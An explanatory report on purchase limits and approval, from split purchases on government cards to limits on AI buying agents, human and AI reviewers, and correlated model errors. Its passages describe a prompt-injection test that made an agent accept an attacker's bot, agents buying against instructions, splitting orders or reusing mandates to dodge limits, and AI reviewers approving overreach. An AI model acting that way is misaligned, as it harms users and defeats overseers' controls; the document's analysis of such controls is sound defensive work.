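Institutions also differ. Coviello and colleagues note that Italy monitors its contracts more closely than most comparable countries. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, they argue that countries with well-educated workforces would probably benefit from fewer rules or looser enforcement. They also think elected officials in Italy behaved well because they feared a scandal before the next election. In Colombia, elected local governments manipulated small purchases more than appointed national bodies did. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño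 suggest this is because mayors and governors there can't run for immediate re-election, and some repay campaign donors with small contracts.

A spike in purchases just below the limit gives a company reason to look at those purchases. If they went to good suppliers at fair prices, the limit is probably too low. If they went to an unknown supplier, it may be fraud.

### Split purchases on US government cards

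US federal rules forbid cardholders to split purchases, but some still do. An audit of GSA's own cards found that split transactions remained a problem, according to *Short Take*, a note from the law firm Jackson Kelly. In a random sample of 35 transactions, 23 lacked the required documents, and the agency could later produce them for only six.

The largest count comes from the Department of Veterans Affairs, where the limit was $10,000. The department's inspector general searched card records for transactions that matched on details such as date, merchant and card number, and found about 226,000 potential split purchases worth more than $560 million, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

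A purchase split to avoid a $10,000 limit must have totaled at least that much, so the $560 million covers at most about 56,000 such purchases. The 226,000 are therefore probably parts of split purchases, averaging about $2,500 each, unless some of the cards had lower limits. Some will also be false alarms, because two hospital wards may order from the same supplier on the same morning without knowing about each other's orders.

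Other audits give very different impressions because they selected transactions differently. The *Purchase Card Initiative Report* (2018) from CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, describes a joint review of 1,255 high-risk transactions. Of these, 501 (40%) broke the rules in one of five common ways, including splitting. The auditors had picked transactions that already looked suspicious, so this rate is a poor guide to card purchases in general.

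Random samples are better for that. GAO estimated that nearly 41% of card transactions from July 2005 to June 2006 lacked either proper authorization or evidence that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. For purchases above $2,500, the rate was 48%. GAO's later review, *Government Purchase Cards*, found little evidence of improper or potentially fraudulent small purchases, though much of the paperwork was still incomplete.

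These findings are compatible, since most cardholders with missing receipts aren't stealing. Similarly, someone who splits an order for laboratory supplies usually gets real supplies, but the government loses competing quotes and an approver's check, which are worth more on some purchases than on others.

Raising a limit removes some of the motive to split purchases. The limit for small federal purchases was $2,500 in the 1990s and rose to $3,000 in 2006 and $10,000 in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards*. A cardholder who would have split a $7,000 order in 2016 could place it whole in 2018.

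### Adding up related purchases

The most direct way to counter splitting is a cumulative limit. Spain adopted one in a reform described in *Thousands of public contracts fail to comply with the law* (2020), an investigation by the Spanish transparency group Civio. A public body may not give one company several small contracts that together exceed €15,000 for goods and services or €40,000 for building work. The investigation found that thousands of contracts broke this rule.

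A purchasing system can enforce such a rule by adding each order to the supplier's recent orders before accepting it. If the total passes the limit, the system refuses the order or sends it to a higher approver.

A buyer can also get around a limit by splitting an order between suppliers, so the system should add up purchases of similar goods whoever sells them. An office that often buys from a good local firm will hit the limit for that supplier without having split anything. Someone should be able to approve an exception quickly, or the office will start using worse suppliers to stay within the rule.

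For low estimates and later additions, the fix is to apply the limit again whenever the price changes. If a $4,900 roof repair turns into a $5,600 one, the request should go to the department head before the supplier does the extra work. The department head has less power at that point than it seems, because refusing the extra $700 could leave the roof half off. So the organization should also compare each buyer's estimates with the final bills. One overrun is normal, but a buyer whose estimates are always $4,900 and whose bills are always higher is probably choosing the estimate to fit the limit.

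To stop buyers picking their approver, the system can assign one from a pool, though that person may know less about the purchase than the buyer's usual manager. Reporting how many emergencies each office has declared and reviewing the files afterwards is usually enough, because a rule that blocks false emergencies will sometimes block real ones.

### Punishing the split itself

American law on cash deposits goes further. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Because people would otherwise deposit $9,000 at a time, Congress made it a crime, called structuring, to break up transactions in order to avoid the report (31 U.S.C. § 5324). Structuring is illegal even if the money was earned legally and all taxes on it were paid.

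The same idea works for purchases. If splitting an order to stay under a limit is itself a disciplinary offense, an auditor doesn't need to prove that the desks were overpriced or that the supplier paid a bribe.

But the offense depends on intent, which is hard to prove and easy to get wrong. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a gambler who had paid a casino debt with bank checks for less than $10,000 each, because the government hadn't proved he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove this the same year.

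This made the law easier to enforce but also easier to misuse. A shop might deposit $9,000 at a time because its insurance doesn't cover more than $10,000 in the till. The tax service seized money from small businesses over deposits like these, and in 2019 Congress limited such seizures to cases where the money came from an illegal source or the deposits were meant to hide another crime.

A company should ask for an explanation before it punishes anyone for splitting an order. It can also define splitting without reference to intent, for instance as any set of orders for the same need within 30 days that together exceed the limit. This definition also suits AI agents, since an agent whose $12,000 order fails might just try two orders of $6,000.

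### Reviewing some purchases below the limit

Audits find split purchases that automated checks miss, but usually after the money is gone. Auditors also tend to start with the largest transactions, and splitting makes transactions smaller. If an organization never checks purchases below its limit, buyers can learn that those purchases go unwatched.

Random review can catch split orders without taking much of managers' time. Suppose software randomly picks 5% of purchases below the limit and holds each one until a manager has looked at it. Someone who splits an order in two has about a 10% chance that the manager sees at least one half. With ten parts, the chance of the manager seeing at least one is about 40%. The manager also has to see the buyer's other recent orders, because half of a split order looks normal on its own. The software should also record when a buyer withdraws a request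 that was picked for review.

The reviews cost more than they save by catching bad purchases, so they are worth doing only if they also deter some. The company in the break-even example makes 1,000 purchases of $5,000 a year. Reviewing 50 of them costs $3,000 and saves $750, for a net cost of $2,250. Bad purchases cost the company $25,000 a year in total, so the reviews are worth it if they deter more than about 9% of those purchases.

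Even so, a buyer who splits a $19,000 order cuts the chance of review from 100% to 10%. The incentive to split comes from the sudden jump in that chance at the limit, which a gradual scale would remove. For example, the company could review each purchase with a probability equal to its amount divided by $20,000, and review everything above $20,000. Purchases of $9,999 and $10,001 would then both have about a 50% chance of review, so a buyer would have no reason to reduce the amount by $2.

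Splitting still helps under this scale, but much less. The manager is certain to review a $20,000 purchase. If the buyer cuts it in half, each half has a 50% chance of review, so the manager has a 75% chance of seeing at least one. With ten parts that chance is 65%, and it never falls below 63%, however many parts there are.

Those 1,000 purchases of $5,000 would now need 250 reviews a year, costing $15,000. That is too much at this company's error rate, so it would want a lower scale. Staff would also no longer know in advance whether an order will go through today or wait for a manager. Most people would find that more annoying than a fixed limit, and they might order early and keep more stock than they need.

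A simpler version has several small steps instead of one big one. The buyer might need one quote up to $2,000, two up to $10,000 and three above that, with a manager's approval required only from $20,000. People will still bunch below each step, but they gain less by it. Colombia's second threshold is ten times its first, the procedure is much heavier above each, and offices bunch below both.

Abolishing a threshold also removes the bunching below it. Chile abolished one of its purchasing thresholds in 2024, and Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found no bunching there afterwards. Raising a threshold only moves the bunching, though buyers no longer have to keep purchases under the old figure. In September 2026 Portugal substantially raised its thresholds for simpler procedures and changed the definition of a contract's estimated value, according to *Amendment to the Public Contracts Code*,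 a summary by the law firm CMS. Contracts should now start to bunch below the new thresholds, and Portuguese records will show how many.

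## Limits now placed on AI agents

Banks and companies now have to decide how to apply such limits to software that buys things. In 2026 Meta and other developers let their AI assistants make purchases with a customer's payment card, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. Agents can use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup if the cardholder enables them. JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents whose users hand over their card details, people familiar with the matter told Mint. All four banks have restricted agents' access to deposit accounts. Agents still make few card purchases. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers are wary of giving a bot the final say.

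A card limit alone doesn't define what an agent may do. In an example from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026), a company approves a renewal with a named supplier, and its agent finds a cheaper quote from another seller. The purchase would be within the card's limit, but the company never approved that seller.

An agent is a model, which decides what to do next, and ordinary software around it, which carries out those decisions and returns the results to the model. A company can therefore put a limit in the payment system, in the software around the model or in the model's instructions, and the choice matters most when the model makes a mistake.

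### Limits in the payment system

Mastercard introduced Agent Pay for Machines in June 2026. A business gives its agent a credential and sets what the agent may buy and how much it may spend, and the system applies those limits when the agent pays, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*.

In a demonstration of Mastercard's payment tool for AI agents, a marketing agency's agent bought social media research and then eight images for a protein bar advertising campaign it had planned, according to the Ukrainian site PSM's *Mastercard представила інструмент для автоматизованих платежів ШІ-агентів*. The agency approved the budget once, and the agent made nine payments to two suppliers within it without asking again. Mastercard has given developers early access to the tool but hasn't announced a general launch.

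Card controls of this kind check a payment against standing rules but don't show what the user asked for this time. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, sends part of the request with the payment in signed records called mandates. The signature shows who approved a record and whether anyone has altered it since.

Suppose a user wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000 as soon as they go on sale, and doesn't want to wait at a screen. Under the rules in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would work like this:

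1. The agent drafts the conditions, and a separate screen shows them to the user. Ordinary code must run that screen, so the model can't change what the user sees there.
2. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, which creates two signed "open" mandates. One covers what the agent may buy and the other covers the budget and the means of payment. Both are tied to this agent's digital key.
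3. The agent finds tickets, and the seller signs the order it is offering.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact order.
5. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the payment against the budget, and the seller checks the order against the user's conditions. Either can refuse.

AP2 requires ordinary code to do these checks, even if a company otherwise uses a language model to deal with agents. If the agent tries to pay $1,400, the check fails, whatever reason the model gives. A seller who isn't sure that the tickets match the request can require the user to come back and confirm.

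The weak points are the steps the agent still controls. It drafts the conditions, so if it leaves out the band's name, a hurried user may sign anyway. It could also use one open mandate twice and buy two pairs of tickets for $2,000. AP2 forbids an agent to present a mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected and the agent has received that rejection. But the agent is the party most likely to break this rule, so the company that supplies the payment credential should keep its own list of used mandates.

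Digital currency wallets can apply limits in much the same way. Fireblocks, which provides such wallets to companies, never gives the agent the keys to the money. The agent asks Fireblocks to sign each payment, and Fireblocks applies the company's list of permitted recipients and its caps per payment and per hour or day. A person has to use a phone app to approve payments above a set amount. Fireblocks warns that its agent software has no spending limit of its own, so customers have to set these rules.

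The wallet's balance also limits losses. Suppose a company puts $200 in an agent's wallet and sets caps of $1 a payment and $20 an hour. An intruder who took over the computer running the agent could empty the wallet in ten hours, but couldn't take more than $200. Fireblocks advises refilling wallets on a schedule. If the refill is automatic and daily, the intruder could take $200 every day until somebody noticed, so a person should check what the agent bought before adding money.

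These limits matter more than card limits because nobody can reverse a blockchain payment once it settles. Fireblocks also recommends requiring two approvers for any change to the rules, so that nobody can raise an agent's limit alone.

### Limits in the software around the model

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, normally asks the user before it edits a file or runs most commands. The user can also list commands it may run without asking and commands it may never run. If the model wrongly decides to delete a database, the surrounding software checks the command against these lists before anything runs.

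A list of permitted actions is only as strict as its broadest entry. A company might forbid the agent to delete files but allow it to run any script, and the agent could then write a script that deletes files.

The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own connections or permissions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a test by the security company Zenity Labs. The testers hid an instruction in material that an agent read (a prompt injection) to make it set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from a bot that the testers controlled.

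An intruder who takes over an agent's computer can switch off the limits that run on it. Fireblocks offers a list of permitted sellers and a confirmation step in its agent software, but only as an extra layer on top of the wallet's rules. A confirmation step also depends on how carefully someone reads the request.

### Limits in the model's instructions

Developers publish rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to stay within the scope the user has agreed to and to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care with destructive actions, and says that stopping to ask a person is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. Because waiting can slow a long task, Anthropic also suggests that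 Claude look for ways to ask a question while it keeps working, or to make its choices easy to reverse.

This is similar to the advice a sensible manager would give a new employee, and it covers cases that nobody thought to list. However, neither company specifies an amount above which a model must ask. A $300 purchase is trivial for a hospital but significant for a student, so whoever deploys the agent has to set the figure.

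Instructions are also the easiest of these limits to get past, because they work only if the model understands them and applies them correctly every time. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent doesn't know an organization's standards unless someone provides them, and that it faces no real consequences for breaking them. An agent may also read instructions from strangers. Over 72 hours, researchers counted 506 attempted prompt injections on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, including 60 copies of one user's post. The count doesn't show how many agents obeyed.

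### Which limits hold when the model errs

| Where the limit sits | If the model makes a mistake | What still gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment system | The limit holds | A bad purchase within the limit, or a contract signed before any payment |
| Software around the model | The limit holds, unless the agent can change it or has a tool that is too broad | A careless approval, or an intruder on the same computer |
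| Model's instructions | The limit may fail along with the model | Anything the model misunderstands, or that a stranger persuades it to do |

If a limit must not be broken, a company should enforce it outside the model. Gong's *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends keeping spending caps, lists of approved recipients and the power to revoke an agent's authority as close to the wallet as possible. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) similarly advises companies to rely on controls they can observe and enforce in the system, and to set stricter limits on actions they can't undo.

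Instructions are still worth writing, because the payment system would accept an order for 200 unneeded chairs if the price and the seller were within the rules. Gong distinguishes checking whether a seller is on the approved list, which software can do, from judging whether the seller is appropriate for the purchase, which calls for signed logs, confidence thresholds and a way to pass doubtful cases to a person.

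Agents can also hand tasks to other agents. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, an agent can't pass on authority it doesn't have, so if an agent with a $500 limit calls one with a $5,000 limit, the $500 limit applies. This works for a single purchase, but an agent could still spend $5,000 in total by giving ten others a $500 task each, so all eleven need to share one cumulative limit.

### An authorization that is out of date

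A limit can be in the right place and still fail because the agent is using an old copy of it. Reid and colleagues describe an imaginary company that authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Technical problems stretch the negotiation with a seller's agent over several days. Meanwhile, a manager realizes the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

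If an agent agrees to an $18,000 deal, a company card with a $10,000 limit would refuse the payment, but the seller may already have set aside or shipped the servers and would expect to be paid. The company's practical remedy is then the marketplace's dispute process. Because a payment limit doesn't stop an agent from agreeing to a deal, the company's system has to check the limit when the agent commits.

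Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent should ask for confirmation before it closes a deal, and that the marketplace could add a cooling-off period in which the buyer can withdraw. An authorization could also expire quickly. If the $20,000 figure had lasted only 24 hours, the agent would have had to fetch a new one and would have found that it was now $10,000. AP2 recommends giving open mandates the shortest life that still lets the agent finish its task. This reduces the same risk, because the conditions a user signs stay fixed even if the user later changes their mind.

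If several agents share a budget, the purchasing system should set the money aside in the same step that checks the limit. Otherwise, two agents could each see that $10,000 remains and each sign a contract for $8,000, even if both check again just before signing.

### Purchases that no company checks as a whole

Several companies can each do their own checks correctly and still let through a purchase that the user forbade. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway.

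Suppose a user tells an agent to search for a product but not to buy it, and the agent places an order anyway. The retailer has a record of the order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the agent's provider has a record of the instruction. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge with the instruction. The user may have given the agent access to the shopping account weeks earlier, and the retailer can't tell that this task was only to search.

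Adding more companies wouldn't help, because none of them checks whether the user wanted this purchase. Punjab National Bank had a similar gap between its messaging system and its ledger, but it owned both systems and could connect them.

Luitel proposes giving each task a reference number that is attached to every request and appears in every company's records. The agent's provider would turn the user's words into limits that other systems can apply, such as "no purchase", and sign them once the user approves them. The retailer would check those limits at the checkout and refuse any order that breaks them. Every company would keep records that reveal any later changes.

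AP2 does part of this. The seller sees the mandate for the goods and the payment companies see the mandate for the money, which protects the user's privacy. A shared code lets an investigator match the two later. A seller who follows AP2 would have refused to sell the shirt, because the user never signed a mandate to buy anything.

But this protects the user only if the seller knows it is dealing with an agent. An agent that logs in with the user's password can look like an ordinary customer, and executives at large banks told Mint that spotting such bots and shutting them off is difficult or impossible.

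AP2 also leaves open how long companies must keep their records and who bears the loss. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* calls liability for an authorized agent's wrong transactions the next battleground for payment companies. For wire transfers, American courts can turn to Article 4A, under which BancorpSouth's offer of dual authorization helped decide who paid. A dispute over a shopper's $30 shirt would fall under different rules, which lawmakers wrote for purchases by people.

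### Law and official guidance

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera with a database. An organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement where it would be disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the fields where one would most expect to find such systems.

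The word "separately" is useful because people who confer can persuade each other, as Schikora's officials did. But two people who separately look at the same blurred photograph can still make the same mistake.

The rule doesn't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to biometric identification.

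In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on July 21, 2026, and it was still a bill in late August. As Luitel describes it, the bill covers agents that act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way, and would generally require them to record their actions in real time. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for proving that a user gave an agent its authority. Luitel criticizes the bill for not expressly requiring records that connect one company's systems with another's, so it might not settle the dispute over the shirt.

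NIST published a draft paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026. It proposes starting with agents inside a single organization and leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. This order makes sense because one organization controls all the systems involved, but shopping agents are the harder case because they also deal with systems that other organizations control.

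Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026) is voluntary guidance written specifically for agents. It asks organizations to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and to decide which actions need a person's approval, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data. The World Economic Forum notes that the framework's expectations also vary by setting, particularly where no single party controls the agents' identity and permissions.

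In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, which Gong cites, 75% of British financial firms used AI. Of those uses, 55% involved some automated decision-making, though few were fully autonomous. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all those that firms named. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned the same year about dependence on outside suppliers and about markets moving together. A company that wants one agent to check another therefore has reason to ask whether both use the same supplier's model.

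The US Treasury has been asking banks about AI and payments, people familiar with the matter told Mint. None of these surveys, warnings and questions sets a spending limit for agents.

### Delegation envelopes

Most of the limits above are fixed figures or lists. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a more general rule, that an agent needs stronger evidence to take more serious actions. The paper uses the term "delegation envelope" for the set of actions an agent may take without asking.

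An action is inside the envelope if it meets four conditions:

- it is what the user asked for;
- it rests on information that the agent may use, such as the current travel policy and not last year's;
- the agent has followed the permitted procedure;
- the agent has the authority to take the action.

Often nobody can be certain that all four hold, so Armesto and Kolb use a probability. Call P the probability that action a meets all the conditions, R its severity, and α the confidence that the organization requires at that severity. The agent may act alone if

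P(a) ≥ α(R(a))

where α never falls as severity rises.

One example is an agent that rebooks a trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It may also put a temporary hold on a seat and draft a message to the traveler. If the fare increase is close to $200, it asks first. It must not buy a ticket outside these terms or change an international trip without approval.

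Suppose the agent is 99% sure of the request, 98% sure that its information is current, 99% sure of the procedure and 97% sure of its authority. If these doubts are independent, it is about 93% sure of all four. That may be enough to hold a seat but not to buy a nonrefundable ticket.

Armesto and Kolb don't say how to choose α, but the break-even formula gives one answer. If asking a person costs c, a wrong action loses L, and the person always answers correctly, the agent should act alone only if (1 − P) × L is less than c. It therefore needs a confidence of at least 1 − c/L. If asking costs $5, that gives:

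| Action | Loss if wrong | Confidence needed to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a seat | $50 | 90% |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | $1,000 | 99.5% |
| Sign a contract | $100,000 | 99.995% |

The last figure means at most one error in 20,000. To confirm that an agent is that reliable, a company would need to see it handle about 60,000 similar contracts without a mistake. Reid and colleagues also note that the confidence language models report is frequently inaccurate. The rule therefore amounts to always asking a person before a severe action.

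The same problem affects smaller decisions if the model estimates its own probabilities, because a model that has misunderstood the request may report the same confidence as one that hasn't. Code can check some conditions, such as whether the flight is domestic and the fare is within $200. An organization would do better to rely on those checks wherever it can and use the model's confidence only to decide when to ask more often.

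Armesto and Kolb also show that judging actions one at a time isn't enough. Segregation of duties, for instance, depends on who took the other steps in a transaction. The envelope therefore needs rules for whole sequences of actions, including a limit on the total cost of all the rebookings.

The proposal is untested. Armesto and Kolb, executives at a software company that makes related products, present it as a framework and outline experiments that could test it. They suggest measuring, for example, whether the envelope stays the same when someone rewords the rules without changing their meaning, since a spending limit that is $200 under one wording and $2,000 under another isn't really a limit.

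## Choosing who approves an AI agent's actions

When an AI agent stops for approval before a severe action, a company can have a person, another AI system, or both in turn decide whether the action should go ahead. The evidence suggests that people do this worse than most approval rules assume, and that a second AI system is less independent of the agent than it looks.

### How often people say yes

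For a long time, the programming agent Claude Code asked users for approval before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

That doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands in a programming session are harmless. In the earlier example, an approver who stopped 60% of bad requests refused only six requests in every 1,000, while these users refused 30. To find out whether they refuse the right ones, somebody has to plant a bad request.

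Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, the research vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

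Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so programmers at work may well do better. The drop within a session is more convincing, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout.

Independent research supports this, though it relies on self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. About a third of those surveyed said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and about a fifth said they approved them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

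Many users turn approval requests off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. Some accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Some cardholders probably split orders for much the same reason.

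Experienced users are more likely to let an agent act without approvals. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

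Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and interrupting. This is plausible, but only about a third of interruptions were to correct the agent or give it missing information. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching also can't stop an action that finishes before anyone can react, such as sending an email.

### Approving things nobody asked for

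People approve bad requests even when they aren't tired. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The study took about 11 minutes and included 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

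Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the out-of-scope ones. They nearly always approved one of these, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome. Excluding that call, they still approved 32%.

In another group, an AI system allowed routine actions and asked the participant about the rest. It correctly referred all seven out-of-scope actions to the participants, but they approved them 46% of the time.

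Another group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions. The "never" rules stopped all 31 actions they covered.

Yan recruited extra people for only this group after the random assignment, and nobody's real money was at risk, so the comparison between groups is weak. But a company can still learn from how people used "ask". If it would never agree to an action, its authority matrix should forbid that action outright, because an approver may agree to it when asked.

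### What the approver can see

An approver often can't tell from the request alone that something is wrong. Suppose a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of requests like this on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. With a plain request, participants approved 55% of the bad actions. Showing them the exact details lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log lowered it to 33%.

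Another version gave the same facts as the log and also stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the new one. Participants approved 24% of bad actions with it, though the improvement over the plain log could be due to chance. They approved 86% of good requests, down from 92% with the plain request.

Approvers took longer when they had better information. The median decision took 16 seconds with the plain request and 39 seconds with the log. At 39 seconds each, one person can make about 90 decisions an hour without a break. If an agent takes 500 actions an hour, it would take more than five people to approve them all.

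Most actions don't need a person's approval. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 actions by agents built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If only those needed approval, an agent taking 500 actions an hour would need it about four times an hour. The share would be much higher for an agent that spends money. The 0.8% figure also comes from Claude judging each action separately, which could miss harm that builds up over several steps.

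It may also help to ask people about larger decisions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but people clearly read the plans.

### An AI system as the reviewer

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used an AI reviewer that allows or blocks each action, instead of asking the user. In October, Anthropic said it would make the reviewer the default in most of its Claude apps.

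The automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers had seen. The testers refused six of the 116 it missed. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6%, they would have refused about 16, so commands that were hard for the AI reviewer to catch seem to have been hard for people too. Adding an inattentive person to the automatic reviewer would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

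| Study | Who approved | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers | 86% |
| Anthropic | AI reviewer, same commands | 11% |
| Yan | People deciding on every action | 40% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers, plain request | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers, full log | 33% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers, combined effect stated | 24% |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the bad actions were different and made up different shares of the requests. Half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues were bad, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request among many harmless ones, which is closer to what an approver at a company faces.

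The AI reviewer did worse on real cases. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 actions in which an agent had gone too far, and the reviewer missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a piece of work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of changes.

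The same version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which makes AI review cheap enough to use on small purchases. In the earlier example, a manager's review cost $60, stopped 60% of bad purchases and broke even on purchases of $20,000. Suppose an AI reviewer stops the same share for 10 cents per review, and sorting out each wrong block costs $60. The average cost is then 34 cents per purchase, and review breaks even on purchases of about $113.

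The manager's threshold should then go up, because the AI reviewer has already stopped most of the bad purchases. If the manager catches 60% of the remaining bad ones, the break-even amount rises from $20,000 to $50,000. It rises further if the manager and the AI reviewer tend to miss the same purchases.

### An AI manager in Anthropic's shop

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs tried putting one AI agent in charge of another. An agent based on Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom, choosing the stock and setting the prices. At first it worked alone and lost money, partly because employees talked it into bad deals. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the next phase, in which a second Claude agent managed the first. The manager required the shop agent to get its approval for all financial decisions and banned prices with a margin below 50%.

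Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items fell by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused over 100, so it must have approved more than 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue from a sale.

The manager refused about one request in nine, far more than Claude Code's users do, but it still wasn't a good check. A company therefore can't judge an approver by its refusal rate alone.

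The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the manager. Anthropic had also upgraded the model, improved the agent's tools and rewritten its instructions, so nobody can separate the effects of these changes. The company credits much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Letting the agent see what the shop had paid for each item also made it less likely to sell at a loss. A separate agent for custom merchandise worked better than the manager, probably because the two agents had clearly different jobs.

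People still had to step in. One employee proposed that the shop fix a price now for a large delivery of onions in January. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agents also had no access to a payment system, so they had to check with a person before buying anything.

### Why two copies of a model are not two people

Anthropic attributes the manager's weaknesses to both agents running on the same model. Two employees with the same job have different memories and experience, so one may know about onion contracts when the other doesn't. Copies of a model have learned the same things from the same data, so making one of them the manager gives it different instructions but no additional knowledge.

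Copies of the same model also have similar inclinations. In the shop, the agent and its manager were both inclined to say yes. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training its models to be helpful, which made them treat customers like friends. The bank Berg studied got good results from a second approver whose incentives opposed the loan officer's. If two copies each have a 10% miss rate and share nine in ten of their misses, adding the second copy lowers the miss rate only to about 9%.

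Using a model from a different company as the approver helps less than one might hope, because the two models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models agreed when both were wrong. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. That pair was an extreme case, but more accurate models tended to share more errors, so choosing the two best models may mean choosing two that make similar mistakes.

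AI reviewers also tend to be too lenient. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judged whether an agent had finished a task on a computer. Two-thirds of their errors came from accepting unfinished work, which was the most common error for every model tested. The models relied far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) also found that AI judges tended to be more lenient than people.

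Some evidence supports combining models. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) used four AI judges to compare two agents on customer service tasks. The judges erred in different directions, so their errors partly cancelled out. But they split two against two in 27% of conversations. On the retail tasks, the estimated gap between the agents was off by 0.5 points when ties counted as rejections, but was exaggerated by 8.3 points when they counted as acceptances.

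The evidence on whether judges favor agents from their own company was mixed. One OpenAI model judged an OpenAI agent's failures too leniently, and another judged them too harshly.

A company can't tell from their suppliers' names whether two models will make different mistakes, so it has to test them on the same set of bad requests. It can then take the cases where at least one model was wrong and count how often both gave the same wrong answer, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does.

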